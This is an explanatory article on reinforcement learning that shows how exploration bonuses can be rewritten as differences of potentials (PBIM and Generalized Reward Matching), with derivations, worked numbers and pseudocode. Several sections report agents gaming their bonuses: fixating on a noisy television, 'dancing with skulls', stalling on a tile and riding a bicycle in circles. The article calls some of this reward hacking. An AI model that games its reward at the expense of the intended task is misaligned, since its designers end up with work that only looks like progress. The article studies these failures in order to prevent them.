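# Converting Exploration Bonuses into Potential-Based Form

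## What is an exploration bonus, how can it mislead an agent, and what is a potential?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from its environment. In many tasks reward is so rare that an agent acting at random may never receive any. Designers then often add an exploration bonus, a second reward for reaching unfamiliar or surprising situations. This can mislead the agent, because the behaviour that maximises the sum of the two rewards may be poor at the task. Some agents settle into collecting the bonus and leave the task undone. One family of remedies rewrites the bonus so that the amounts given during one attempt at the task cancel out by the end of that attempt. These remedies use a potential, which is a number assigned to each situation, and a theorem about differences of potentials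 from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

### A task with a single reward

DoorKey is a puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing agents. The agent has to find a key on an 8-by-8 grid, carry it to a locked door, unlock the door and walk to a goal in the bottom-right corner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) studies exploration bonuses on a version that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An episode ends after 640 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

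A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open. An action is one of the available moves, such as turning left or stepping forward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing among them, and gives each action a probability in each state. One attempt at the puzzle, from the start to the goal or the time limit, is an episode, and N stands for the number of steps in it. The standard model of such problems, the Markov decision process, requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the reward only on those two and the state that follows. Nothing earlier matters. (The DoorKey agent actually sees just a 7-by-7 patch in front of it, which makes the puzzle partially observable, but the definitions here refer to the full state.)

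Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the return of an episode is the sum

U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γ^(N−1) R_(N−1),

where Rₙ is the task reward at step n. In DoorKey only the last term can differ from zero. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its 36th step has a return of 0.99^35, about 0.70, and one that needs 60 steps has about 0.55. Discounting is the only reason to hurry.

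The value V(s) of a state s under some policy is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. There may be several optimal policies (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*), but they all share the same value functions, V* and Q*. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q* in each state. This choice depends only on how the actions within a state rank, so adding the same number to all their values would not change it.

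The agent needs rewards to learn any of this. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents that had only this reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received an exploration bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Designers therefore have good reason to use bonuses in tasks like this one, where agents learn nothing without them.

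Designers usually add the bonus F to the task reward R. As Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent then trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it by R alone. A policy that is optimal for R + F can therefore perform badly on R.

### Three ways to pay for novelty

The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of visits to state s so far. The agent receives 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s) on each visit. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work that uses both forms. In their DoorKey experiments, Forbes and colleagues use α/n(s), where α sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. The agent receives α on its first visit to a state, α/2 on its second, and α/3 on its third. For these counts, a state consists only of the agent's position and whether it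 holds the key, and the counts reset each episode.

Tallies don't work well when states are something like camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. One alternative is the pseudo-count, which uses a statistical model of past observations to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. Another is to measure surprise instead of counting.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes the second route. A neural network, the encoder φ, compresses each observation x into a short list of features. A second network, the forward model f, predicts the features of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction, ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖². The bonus is high where the agent has spent little time, because the forward model has had little data to learn from there and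 makes large errors. The encoder learns its features from a side task called inverse dynamics, which is to infer the action taken between two successive observations. Features that help with this task tend to describe what the agent can affect and leave out things like drifting clouds in the background.

Instead of predicting the future, Random Network Distillation (RND) trains a predictor network to reproduce the output of a target network with fixed random weights on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is small on observations like those in the training data and larger on unfamiliar ones. To check that the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell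 steadily as the number of its training examples rose. A predictor could in principle copy the target everywhere and make the bonus zero, but ordinary training did not find such a predictor.

Unlike the task reward R(s, a, s′), none of these bonuses is a function of a single transition. An agent that steps onto the same tile twice, from the same neighbouring tile and by the same action, receives α the first time and α/2 the second. The two network-based bonuses depend on a longer history, since the predictor's weights reflect every observation in training, from this episode and all earlier ones. In the curiosity module, the forward model improves while the features it has to predict also change as the encoder learns. A reward whose rule changes over time in this way is nonstationary, so the agent's estimate of an action's value goes out of date even when nothing in the environment has changed.

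The DoorKey tally is the mildest case because its rule stays the same throughout training. One could make it an ordinary reward function by including the whole table of visits in the state, but this would create an enormous number of states. Bahrpeyma distinguishes more generally between a fixed rule applied to a changing argument and a rule that training itself revises. The curiosity module and RND are of the second kind.

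The bonuses also differ in whether they fade over training. A bonus based on lifetime visit counts shrinks wherever the agent keeps returning. The RND bonus also shrinks as the predictor learns. Yuan considers such fading a drawback because the agent loses its incentive to explore. A bonus based on per-episode counts shrinks within each episode but resets at the start of the next, so a policy that exploits it earns as much in the last episode of training as in the first. The curiosity bonus fades only where the forward model can learn to predict what happens.

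### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong: the model has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training has failed to find a good fit. Only the first concerns novelty, but a bonus equal to the prediction error rewards the agent for error from any of the four.

Suppose a screen somewhere in the environment shows one of two pictures at random, and the encoder represents them by the numbers 0 and 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step, however long the agent watches. If a bonus does not fade, it soon outweighs a task reward that comes only once. At γ = 0.99, a steady bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to a discounted total of almost 2 over an episode of 640 steps, while the goal in DoorKey is worth 1 at most. This is called the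 noisy-television problem, and *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the result as reward hacking because the policy with the highest total reward is to keep watching the screen, even though the agent learns nothing useful from it.

The problem began as a thought experiment, which Burda and colleagues tested by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics features and random features. In long enough runs, however, agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently, so the trap was less absolute than the thought experiment suggests.

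The problem also occurred without an added television in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and very few rewards. The experimenters ran it with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of the random repeats, no model can predict whether the next step near the boundary will take the agent across, so the error there never goes away. The agent finished with a mean score of 400, against 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. Forbes and colleagues mention another case, an agent that a programmer was training to play Pokémon.

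Inverse-dynamics features should leave out a screen that the agent cannot affect, because the screen carries no information about the agent's actions. A remote control brings the problem back, because the agent's actions then change the picture and the features may retain it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points to this weakness and traces the problem back to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both the prediction-error bonus and the first fix, which was to reward the decrease in error over time instead of its absolute level. Watching noise produces no such decrease. But measuring improvement is computationally demanding at scale, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a newer version of the idea called Learning Progress Monitoring, still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

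Visit counts do better here, at least in small grids. If a screen cycles through a few pictures, the count bonus for each picture soon shrinks. But if the screen never ran out of new pictures, each one would count as a first visit and earn the full bonus.

### Dancing with skulls

RND avoids the television because its target is a deterministic function of the observation, so the predictor never has to predict a random outcome. Designers can also choose a target that the predictor can represent. The bonus fades, too. Even so, Burda and colleagues found that once a trained agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably obtain, it often settled into a routine of interacting with dangerous objects, which they called "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges.

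Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and hard to survive in, so they are rare in the agent's experience, the predictor learns them slowly, and the bonus there lasts longer than it does elsewhere. That fits the mechanism well, but they report what they saw in the agents' play and ran no experiment to isolate the cause. It is also unclear how much task reward the agent loses by dancing, since the dancing starts after the agent has taken what it can reliably get. The case does show that a fading bonus can still shape behaviour late in training, because it fades at different speeds in different places.

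Exploration bonuses often help an agent score. In the large-scale study, agents with no task reward, only a curiosity bonus on inverse-dynamics features, outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suspect that game designers lay out levels so that new things and points tend to lie in the same direction. In some games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play, and an agent's designer cannot tell from the bonus alone which kind of game it is.

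### When standing still pays

Fixation needs neither randomness nor a neural network. The DoorKey tally is enough, and there one can calculate exactly when it sets in.

Suppose that the agent has been on its current tile for n steps of the episode, counting the present one, and could now take the reward of 1. It can do so at once, or it can first waste t steps by turning left and right on the spot. Wasting t steps shrinks the value of the goal from 1 to γ^t, so the cost is 1 − γ^t. Meanwhile the tally pays α/(n+1) for the first wasted step, α/(n+2) for the next, and so on, each with its discount. Forbes and colleagues conclude that stalling beats going to the goal when

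1 − γ^t < Σ αγ^j / (n + j + 1), summed over j from 0 to t − 1.

If the agent has just entered a tile (n = 1) and wastes a single step (t = 1), the right-hand side is α/2. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent gains 0.0125 by stalling and loses 0.005, so it does better to stall. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it gains 0.0025 and loses 0.01, so it does better to move on.

Since 1 − γ^t equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1)), we can compare the gain from staying on the tile with the loss from waiting step by step, and the discounts cancel. Another step on the tile is worth taking as long as α/(n + j + 1) is larger than 1 − γ, which means the number of the coming visit, n + j + 1, must be smaller than α/(1 − γ). In the first setting that ratio is 5, so the second, third and fourth visits increase the agent's return and the fifth leaves it unchanged. Standing still for three steps gives the agent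 a net gain of about 0.012. In the second setting the ratio is 0.5, and the agent gains nothing by stalling for any number of steps.

The ratio also shows a trade-off in choosing γ. If an agent has to learn from a distant reward, its designer will want γ close to 1 so that the reward still has some value at the start of the episode. But the agent then loses little by delaying the reward. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the ratio, just as doubling the bonus would.

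The inequality makes several simplifications, some of which understate the incentive to delay and some of which overstate it. It treats the goal as one move away. When the goal is further off, its present value is lower, so postponing it loses less, but stalling also postpones the bonuses on the tiles along the way. In the first setting, with ten unvisited tiles between the agent and the goal, those bonuses are worth about 0.24 at the start and the goal about 0.95. One step of delay then loses roughly 0.006 (ignoring any bonus on the goal tile itself), while stalling still earns 0.0125. The inequality also compares only two plans. A detour over unvisited tiles earns the full α per step, twice what the first step of stalling earns, so the incentive to delay is if anything stronger than the formula suggests. Finally, the inequality concerns which policy is optimal for R + F, not what a given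 learning algorithm will find in a given number of steps.

Making α smaller discourages stalling in the second setting, but it also gives the agent less guidance toward the key and the door. The designer has to find a safe value by trial and error for each environment.

### Potentials

The same pattern appeared in older work with hand-made rewards. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported on an agent that rode a simulated bicycle and received extra reward for moving towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in small circles, because it collected the extra reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the part that led away. An agent can collect this kind of reward over and over by repeating the same behaviour.

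The cure in Ng and colleagues is to charge for leaving a situation what the agent received for entering it. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The shaping reward, the usual name for an added reward that guides learning, is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Suppose that in DoorKey the potential is 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting for a moment. Picking up the key pays 1 and dropping it costs 1. An agent could pick it up and drop it all day without gaining anything, whereas a plain bonus of 1 per pick-up would make that routine the best policy in the game.

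With discounting the bookkeeping works out as well. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because the middle folds up. Over N steps it comes to

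γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the process runs on for ever, with γ below 1 and potentials that stay within bounds, the first term shrinks to nothing. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. The same holds from any state s onwards, and averaging over the possible futures gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the action value with the shaping reward included. The action a does not appear in the last term. Every action in s loses the same amount, their ranking stays as it was, and the optimal policies with the shaping reward are the optimal policies without it. This property is policy invariance. It holds for any choice of Φ, including a foolish one; a foolish potential can slow learning down, but it cannot change which policies are best.

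Potential-based shaping differs from a count bonus in how it treats stalling. An agent that stands still for one step in a state with potential Φ(s) receives γΦ(s) − Φ(s). When it leaves on the next step, the −Φ(s) term is discounted to −γΦ(s). These add up to −Φ(s), the same as if it had left at once. Standing still therefore neither gains nor loses shaping reward, and its only disadvantage is that it delays the task reward.

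*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. If a designer knows nothing more about the decision process, only a difference of potentials is sure to be a safe transition reward to add, because any other added reward leads to a suboptimal policy in some process. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks. For example, the tally is harmless with respect to stalling in the second setting above.

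### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that Φ is fixed. An exploration bonus has to reflect what the agent has already seen, so a fixed potential is of little use for it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed the restriction by letting the potential depend on time as well:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the moment at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the moment at which it arrived in s′. The sum telescopes as before, provided that each state's potential enters both of its terms with the same value, the one it had on arrival.

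This condition is easy to break in code. If a state has a potential of 1.0 when the agent enters, and a network update lowers it to 0.6 before the agent leaves, a program that recomputes the potential on departure will subtract only 0.6. Ignoring the discount, the agent then gains a net 0.4 from the visit. Storing the potential from arrival and subtracting that value on departure avoids the error.

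Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy before its potential settles, which researchers had assumed was impossible. They illustrated this with agents whose potentials were random numbers that never stabilised. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to using no shaping and starting the agent with different initial estimates, Q(s, a) = Φ(s). Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of initial estimates can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes later, so a designer can keep influencing where the agent explores throughout training. The equivalence result and the proofs for changing potentials both require an agent that picks actions by the differences between their values, as the common selection rules do.

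Exploration bonuses based on counts, curiosity error or RND error are not potential differences. Each adds a positive reward step after step, and no later term subtracts it. Forbes and colleagues, among others, have found ways to convert such bonuses into potential-based form.

### The last step of an episode

Shaping needs one more precaution when episodes end after N steps, because the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish and depends on the final state, and therefore on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to either of two goals, and both end the episode. The first has potential 1000 and gives no task reward. The second has potential 10 and gives a task reward of 100, so it is the better choice. With shaping, however, moving to the first goal is worth 1000γ and moving to the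 second is worth 100 + 10γ. The first is larger for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, so at any commonly used discount factor, shaping makes the agent prefer the goal with no task reward.

Grześ himself had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero. The shaping rewards then sum to γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) − Φ(s₀), so the potential of the second-to-last state can distort the choice in the same way. Setting the potential of the terminal state to zero, without changing the shaping formula, does solve the problem. In the example, the two moves are then worth 0 and 100, as they should be.

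"Terminal" here means the state in which an episode ends. DoorKey has a limit of 640 steps, so any tile can be terminal if time runs out while the agent is on it. The same tile keeps its ordinary potential in episodes where the agent passes through it and continues. Grześ notes that the rule also applies to potentials that change over time.

Suppose the potential has risen to 8 before the agent's last move. Because the potential is zero at the end, the shaping reward for that move is γ·0 − 8 = −8. This penalty cancels in one step the shaping reward the agent received over many steps as the potential rose.

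## How can any bonus be rewritten as a difference of potentials?

A designer who has a potential gets the shaping reward by subtraction. With an exploration bonus, the designer instead starts with the reward, such as α/n(s) or a network's error, and needs a potential whose differences reproduce it. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) made the first general attempt at this.

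### Learning a potential from a reward

The intended use was advice from a human expert. Suppose the expert wants to encourage the same action in two states, and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0 (ignoring the discount), and the encouragement disappears. The expert would find it easier to specify the reward directly, say 1 whenever the agent takes the action, and let a program find the potential.

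Their program learns it. Alongside its usual action values Q(s, a), the agent maintains a second set of values Φ(s, a), which it trains on the negative of the expert's reward F. Once these values have settled, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −F(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. Moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = F(s, a), so the difference of potentials equals the reward that the expert asked for. For example, if the expert pays 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, Φ settles at −100 everywhere, and each step pays 0.99 · (−100) + 100 = 1.

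Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start, and advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the advice as a plain extra reward got worse during training because they found a way to collect it repeatedly without finishing. Agents that received it through Φ learned faster than agents with no advice. This experiment used only good advice, so it did not test the effect of bad advice.

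The method also needs a reward F that stays the same. The difference of potentials matches F only after Φ has converged, and Φ cannot converge while F keeps changing. Forbes and colleagues say this is why the method does not suit most exploration bonuses. For a novelty bonus, the mismatch is worst when the agent first enters a state, which is when the bonus is largest and matters most. If all potentials start at zero, the agent receives γ·0 − 0 = 0 on that first visit. By the time Φ converges, the agent has visited the state often and it is no longer novel. Harutyunyan and colleagues themselves left inconsistent rewards to future work.

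### Why the first method was not policy-invariant

Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that their method leaves the optimal policies unchanged if Φ starts at zero. In their calculation, the shaping rewards telescope to −Φ₀(s, a), the negative of the initial potential, which needs no correction if it is zero for every action.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is wrong (Harutyunyan is one of the paper's authors). An action value is a sum that begins when the agent takes the action, so what remains after telescoping is the potential at that moment:

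Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

The initial potential is the right term only for the first action. After that, Φ has moved away from zero, by more for some actions than for others. Suppose two actions are worth 0.5 and 0.4, and the expert has been recommending the second, so its potential has fallen to −1 while the first action's is still 0. With shaping, their values become 0.5 and 1.4, and the agent picks the worse action. This cannot happen when potentials depend only on the state.

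Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a grid of four tiles, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser who gave 1 for moves away from it. An agent without advice learned the shortest path, but the agent with a learned potential did not, even when it chose half of its actions at random early in training.

A known correction adds Φₜ(s, a) back whenever the agent compares actions. With this correction, the agent learned the shortest path despite the bad advice. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a lag in the Q-values. Good advice keeps pushing the potentials of the recommended actions further below zero, while the agent's Q-values still reflect earlier potentials that were closer to zero. Adding back the latest potential therefore subtracts too much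 from the values of the recommended actions.

A conversion for exploration bonuses therefore has to cope with a reward that changes, and with a potential that depends on the agent's actions.

### Any sequence of bonuses is a difference already

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024) introduced Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), a method that does both. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gave the full derivation two months later.

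Take one episode of N steps, in which the agent earns the bonuses F₀, F₁, …, F_(N−1). Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end. (Earlier, U was the return from the task reward. From here on it is the same kind of sum for the bonus alone.)

Uₜ = Fₜ + γFₜ₊₁ + γ²Fₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(N−1−t) F_(N−1)

Everything after the first term is γ times the sum that starts one step later, so Uₜ = Fₜ + γUₜ₊₁. Rearranged:

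Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁.

Define the potential at step t as Φₜ = −Uₜ. The right-hand side becomes γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, which is the form that shaping requires. The argument doesn't rely on any property of the bonus, so it holds whether the values come from a count, a neural network or random draws.

Uₜ includes bonuses that the agent has not yet received, but the program never has to calculate it. The program only gives the agent Fₜ, which it can calculate, and Fₜ equals the difference between the two potentials whatever their values turn out to be. The potential that Harutyunyan and colleagues learned was an estimate of the average of −Uₜ over possible futures. Forbes and colleagues don't use this estimate, so nothing has to converge and the bonus can change.

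So far, though, the agent receives exactly the rewards it received before, and an agent that used to watch the noisy television would go on watching it. Telescoping shows what is missing. From step t to the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φₜ.

Φ_N is zero because no bonuses remain once the episode is over, which satisfies Grześ's rule about terminal states. But the other term, −Φₜ, equals Uₜ, the sum of all the bonuses still to come, and this depends on what the agent does at step t. The same dependence on actions spoiled the 2015 method, since it makes an action that leads to more bonuses look better.

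### Resetting the last potential

One choice is still open, the value of the final potential. PBIM gives up the zero and uses this potential to cancel Uₜ.

To find the right value, require that the shaping rewards of the whole episode sum to zero. Then γ^N Φ_N − Φ₀ = 0, and since Φ₀ = −U₀,

Φ_N = −U₀/γ^N.

This looks ahead to nothing, because by the end of the episode every bonus is on record.

It remains to check that the same value also works from the middle of an episode. From step t onwards, the shaping rewards now sum to −U₀/γ^t + Uₜ. Split U₀ into the bonuses from before step t and those from step t on. The second group is γ^t Uₜ. After division by γ^t it cancels against +Uₜ, and what remains is −Dₜ, where

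Dₜ = F₀/γ^t + F₁/γ^(t−1) + … + Fₜ₋₁/γ.

Dₜ, the agent's debt at step t, consists only of bonuses the agent has already received, so nothing it does from now on can change Dₜ. Every action available at step t lowers the agent's future return by this same amount, so the actions rank as they would under the task reward alone. This holds as long as later actions can't change a bonus the agent has already received, which is true of count-based, curiosity and RND bonuses. Forbes and colleagues call such bonuses future-agnostic.

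What does the agent actually receive? At every step except the last, both potentials are as before, so it receives Fₜ as usual. At the last step, N−1, it receives

γΦ_N − Φ_(N−1) = −U₀/γ^(N−1) + F_(N−1).

U₀/γ^(N−1) contains the last bonus F_(N−1) with a weight of exactly 1, so the two cancel. The rule is then

F′ₜ = Fₜ, for t < N−1

F′_(N−1) = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) Fₙ, summed over n from 0 to N−2.

The exponent n+1−N is always negative, so the agent gives back more than it received. Each bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ for every step between when the agent receives it and when it gives it back, which offsets the discount.

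### A four-step episode

Let γ = 0.9 and N = 4, and let the first three bonuses be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The last reward is

−(1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 0.25/0.9) = −(1.372 + 0.617 + 0.278) ≈ −2.267.

The table adds a fourth bonus of 0.125 to show what happens to it.

| Step | Bonus F | Potential Φ | Converted bonus F′ | F′ discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.744 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.826 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
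| 2 | 0.25 | −0.363 | 0.25 | 0.2025 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −2.267 | −1.6525 |
| End | | −2.658 | | Total: 0 |

The fourth bonus changes all of the potentials but none of the converted bonuses. If it were 10 instead of 0.125, the last converted bonus would still be −2.267. The final step's bonus drops out because it would be added and subtracted in the same step. In a one-step episode, the converted bonus is therefore zero.

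Now suppose that at step 2 the agent considers a different action, one that would earn a bonus of 0.8 instead of 0.25. The last reward would then be −2.878. From step 2 onward, the original action returns 0.25 − 0.9 · 2.267 and the alternative returns 0.8 − 0.9 · 2.878. Both equal −1.790, which is −D₂, so the larger bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer the alternative.

The exponent is worth checking in code, because dividing by γ once too often would make the last reward −2.519 and the episode's sum −0.184. The agent would then receive a small net penalty in proportion to the bonuses it had collected, which would give it a new reason to avoid exploring.

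The rule also removes the incentive to stall in DoorKey. The last step subtracts all the bonus the agent earned by turning on the spot, so stalling only lowers the agent's return by delaying the goal.

### A penalty wherever the episode ends

The cancellation holds only over a whole episode, but an agent in training has to estimate each state's value from the rewards it receives there. Most exploration bonuses are never negative, so under PBIM the agent receives small positive rewards throughout the episode and one very large negative reward at the end. Forbes and colleagues warn that it may at first learn that the states it tends to occupy late in an episode are bad and those near the start are good. In a task that calls for exploration, the opposite is often true, because the reward is far from where the agent begins.

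The effect can be large in DoorKey. Suppose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, and an agent enters a fresh state on each of its first 35 steps, then reaches the goal on the 36th. The penalty that offsets the earlier bonuses is about 0.96. The goal reward is 1, so the agent receives a total of only 0.04 on the final step. If the agent instead reaches the 640-step limit without success, the bonus from the first step alone leads to a penalty of about 0.62, almost 25 times the original bonus.

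None of this is a good reason to avoid the goal. The agent owes the same discounted amount however the episode ends, and delaying the end only makes the debt grow. But the agent has to learn this from experience, and the debt is hard for it to observe. Two agents on the same tile can owe very different amounts, depending on what each did earlier in its episode, and a policy that depends only on the tile has to average over these cases.

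Policy invariance implies that an agent that converges to an optimal policy will have unlearned such associations, but it does not bound how long that takes. In two of the three DoorKey settings that Forbes and colleagues tried, agents using this form of PBIM had not learned to reach the goal by the end of training.

### Subtracting the average bonus

Their remedy is to centre the bonuses on zero. Let F̄ be the mean bonus in training so far. At each step before the last, the agent receives Fₜ − F̄ instead of Fₜ, and the last step repays these adjusted amounts:

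F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄, for t < N−1

F′_(N−1) = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) F′ₙ, summed over n from 0 to N−2.

Fₜ − F̄ is itself a bonus that depends only on the past, so the same conversion applies to it without a new derivation.

If the mean is 0.5 in the four-step example, the first three rewards become 0.5, 0 and −0.25. The last becomes −(0.5/0.9³ − 0.25/0.9) ≈ −0.408, less than a fifth of its former size, and the discounted total is again zero. The agent now receives a positive reward for situations that are more novel than average and a negative reward for those that are less novel. The last reward is positive after an episode with unusually little novelty.

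Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step would normally give the agent an incentive to end episodes early, so that less is subtracted. Here the last step adds back the total subtracted, which removes that incentive.

Forbes and colleagues write that the expected bonus is now zero at every step, including the last. This is exactly true only if the average bonus is the same at every point in an episode. Bonuses based on a tally that restarts with each episode tend to be larger at the beginning, when everything is new. These early bonuses have also grown the most by the time they are subtracted at the last step, so some of the penalty remains. In the example, the first three bonuses have a mean of 0.583, and even if the program subtracts exactly that, the last reward is −0.098, though this is a small fraction of 2.267.

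Forbes and colleagues report two ways of computing the mean. Their first experiments used a running mean over the bonuses from all parallel copies of the environment within one training epoch. Their later paper describes a cumulative average since the start of training for the DoorKey tests. The two can differ considerably for a bonus that fades. As the predictor in RND improves, a cumulative average will stay above the current bonuses for a long time, so the adjusted bonus will be negative at most steps. This does not affect the cancellation, but it makes the rewards lopsided again, with the signs reversed.

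### The procedure in code

A program does not have to store the bonuses of an episode and add them up at the end. The debt can be updated step by step, since Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ + F′ₜ)/γ. In the unnormalised example it goes from 0 to 1.111, then to 1.790 and finally to 2.267, which is the amount due at the last step. In pseudocode:

```
mean = 0, count = 0                  # these persist across episodes

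for each episode:
    debt = 0
    until the episode ends:
        choose an action and carry it out
        observe the task reward R and whether the episode is over
        F = exploration bonus for this step

        if the episode is over:
            F' = -debt
        else:
            F' = F - mean            # without normalisation: F' = F
            debt = (debt + F') / gamma

        count = count + 1
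        mean = mean + (F - mean) / count
        train the agent on R + F'
```

An episode also ends when time runs out, which triggers the repayment just as reaching the goal does. The mean can safely change mid-episode because the debt records the amounts the agent received. A program that runs several copies of the environment in parallel needs a separate debt for each copy, though the copies can share a mean. If a training batch stops partway through an episode, the program must carry the debt over to the next batch, because resetting it to zero would leave the agent with bonuses that it never repays.

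The conversion adds only a few arithmetic operations per step and stores one number per running episode, plus the mean and the count. By comparison, the 2015 method has to train a second value function throughout, which takes time and memory in proportion to the size of that function. PBIM does not reduce the computation needed for the bonus itself, so an agent that uses RND still has to train the predictor network.

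The rule also adds no new parameters to tune. It uses the agent's existing discount factor and always deducts the bonuses at the last step, although Forbes and colleagues later generalised it to allow earlier deductions. The scale α still matters for learning, because a larger α gives the agent a stronger push towards new states and a larger deduction at the end.

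## When should a bonus be repaid?

PBIM takes back every bonus at the last step of the episode, but the bonuses would also cancel if the agent repaid them earlier. The agent could repay a bonus from step 0 at step 1, at step 50, or in parts over several steps. The repayment offsets the bonus exactly as long as it grows by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. Forbes and colleagues used this flexibility to build a family of conversions called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which includes PBIM.

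### The matching function

A GRM conversion needs a repayment schedule. The matching function m(t, t′) gives the share of the bonus from step t′ that the agent repays at step t, as a number between 0 and 1. At each step the agent receives the current bonus minus whatever falls due:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) Fᵢ m(t, i), summed over i from 0 to t.

The factor γ^(i−t) makes later repayments larger. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 at step 0, then repays half at step 1 and half at step 3. The repayments are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 and 0.5/0.9³ ≈ 0.686. Each is worth 0.5 when discounted to step 0.

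The schedule's shares for each bonus must add up to 1 over the episode, so that the agent repays the bonus exactly once in total. The share m(t, t′) must also be zero whenever t′ comes after t, so that the agent never repays a bonus before receiving it.

These conditions are enough to protect the optimal policies. When an agent's converted bonuses are added up from step t to the end of the episode, each new bonus cancels with its full repayment, which comes at the same step or later. This leaves only the agent's outstanding debt, which is the part of earlier bonuses not yet repaid, with the growth it has accumulated. As under PBIM, no action at step t can change this debt, provided that the bonus is future-agnostic.

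The argument would fail if the bonus were repaid before the agent could collect it. If a program deducted reward at step 2 for a bonus available at step 5, then from step 3 onwards the agent would face no further deduction for collecting the bonus. It would have a reason to pursue the bonus even when that made it do worse at the task.

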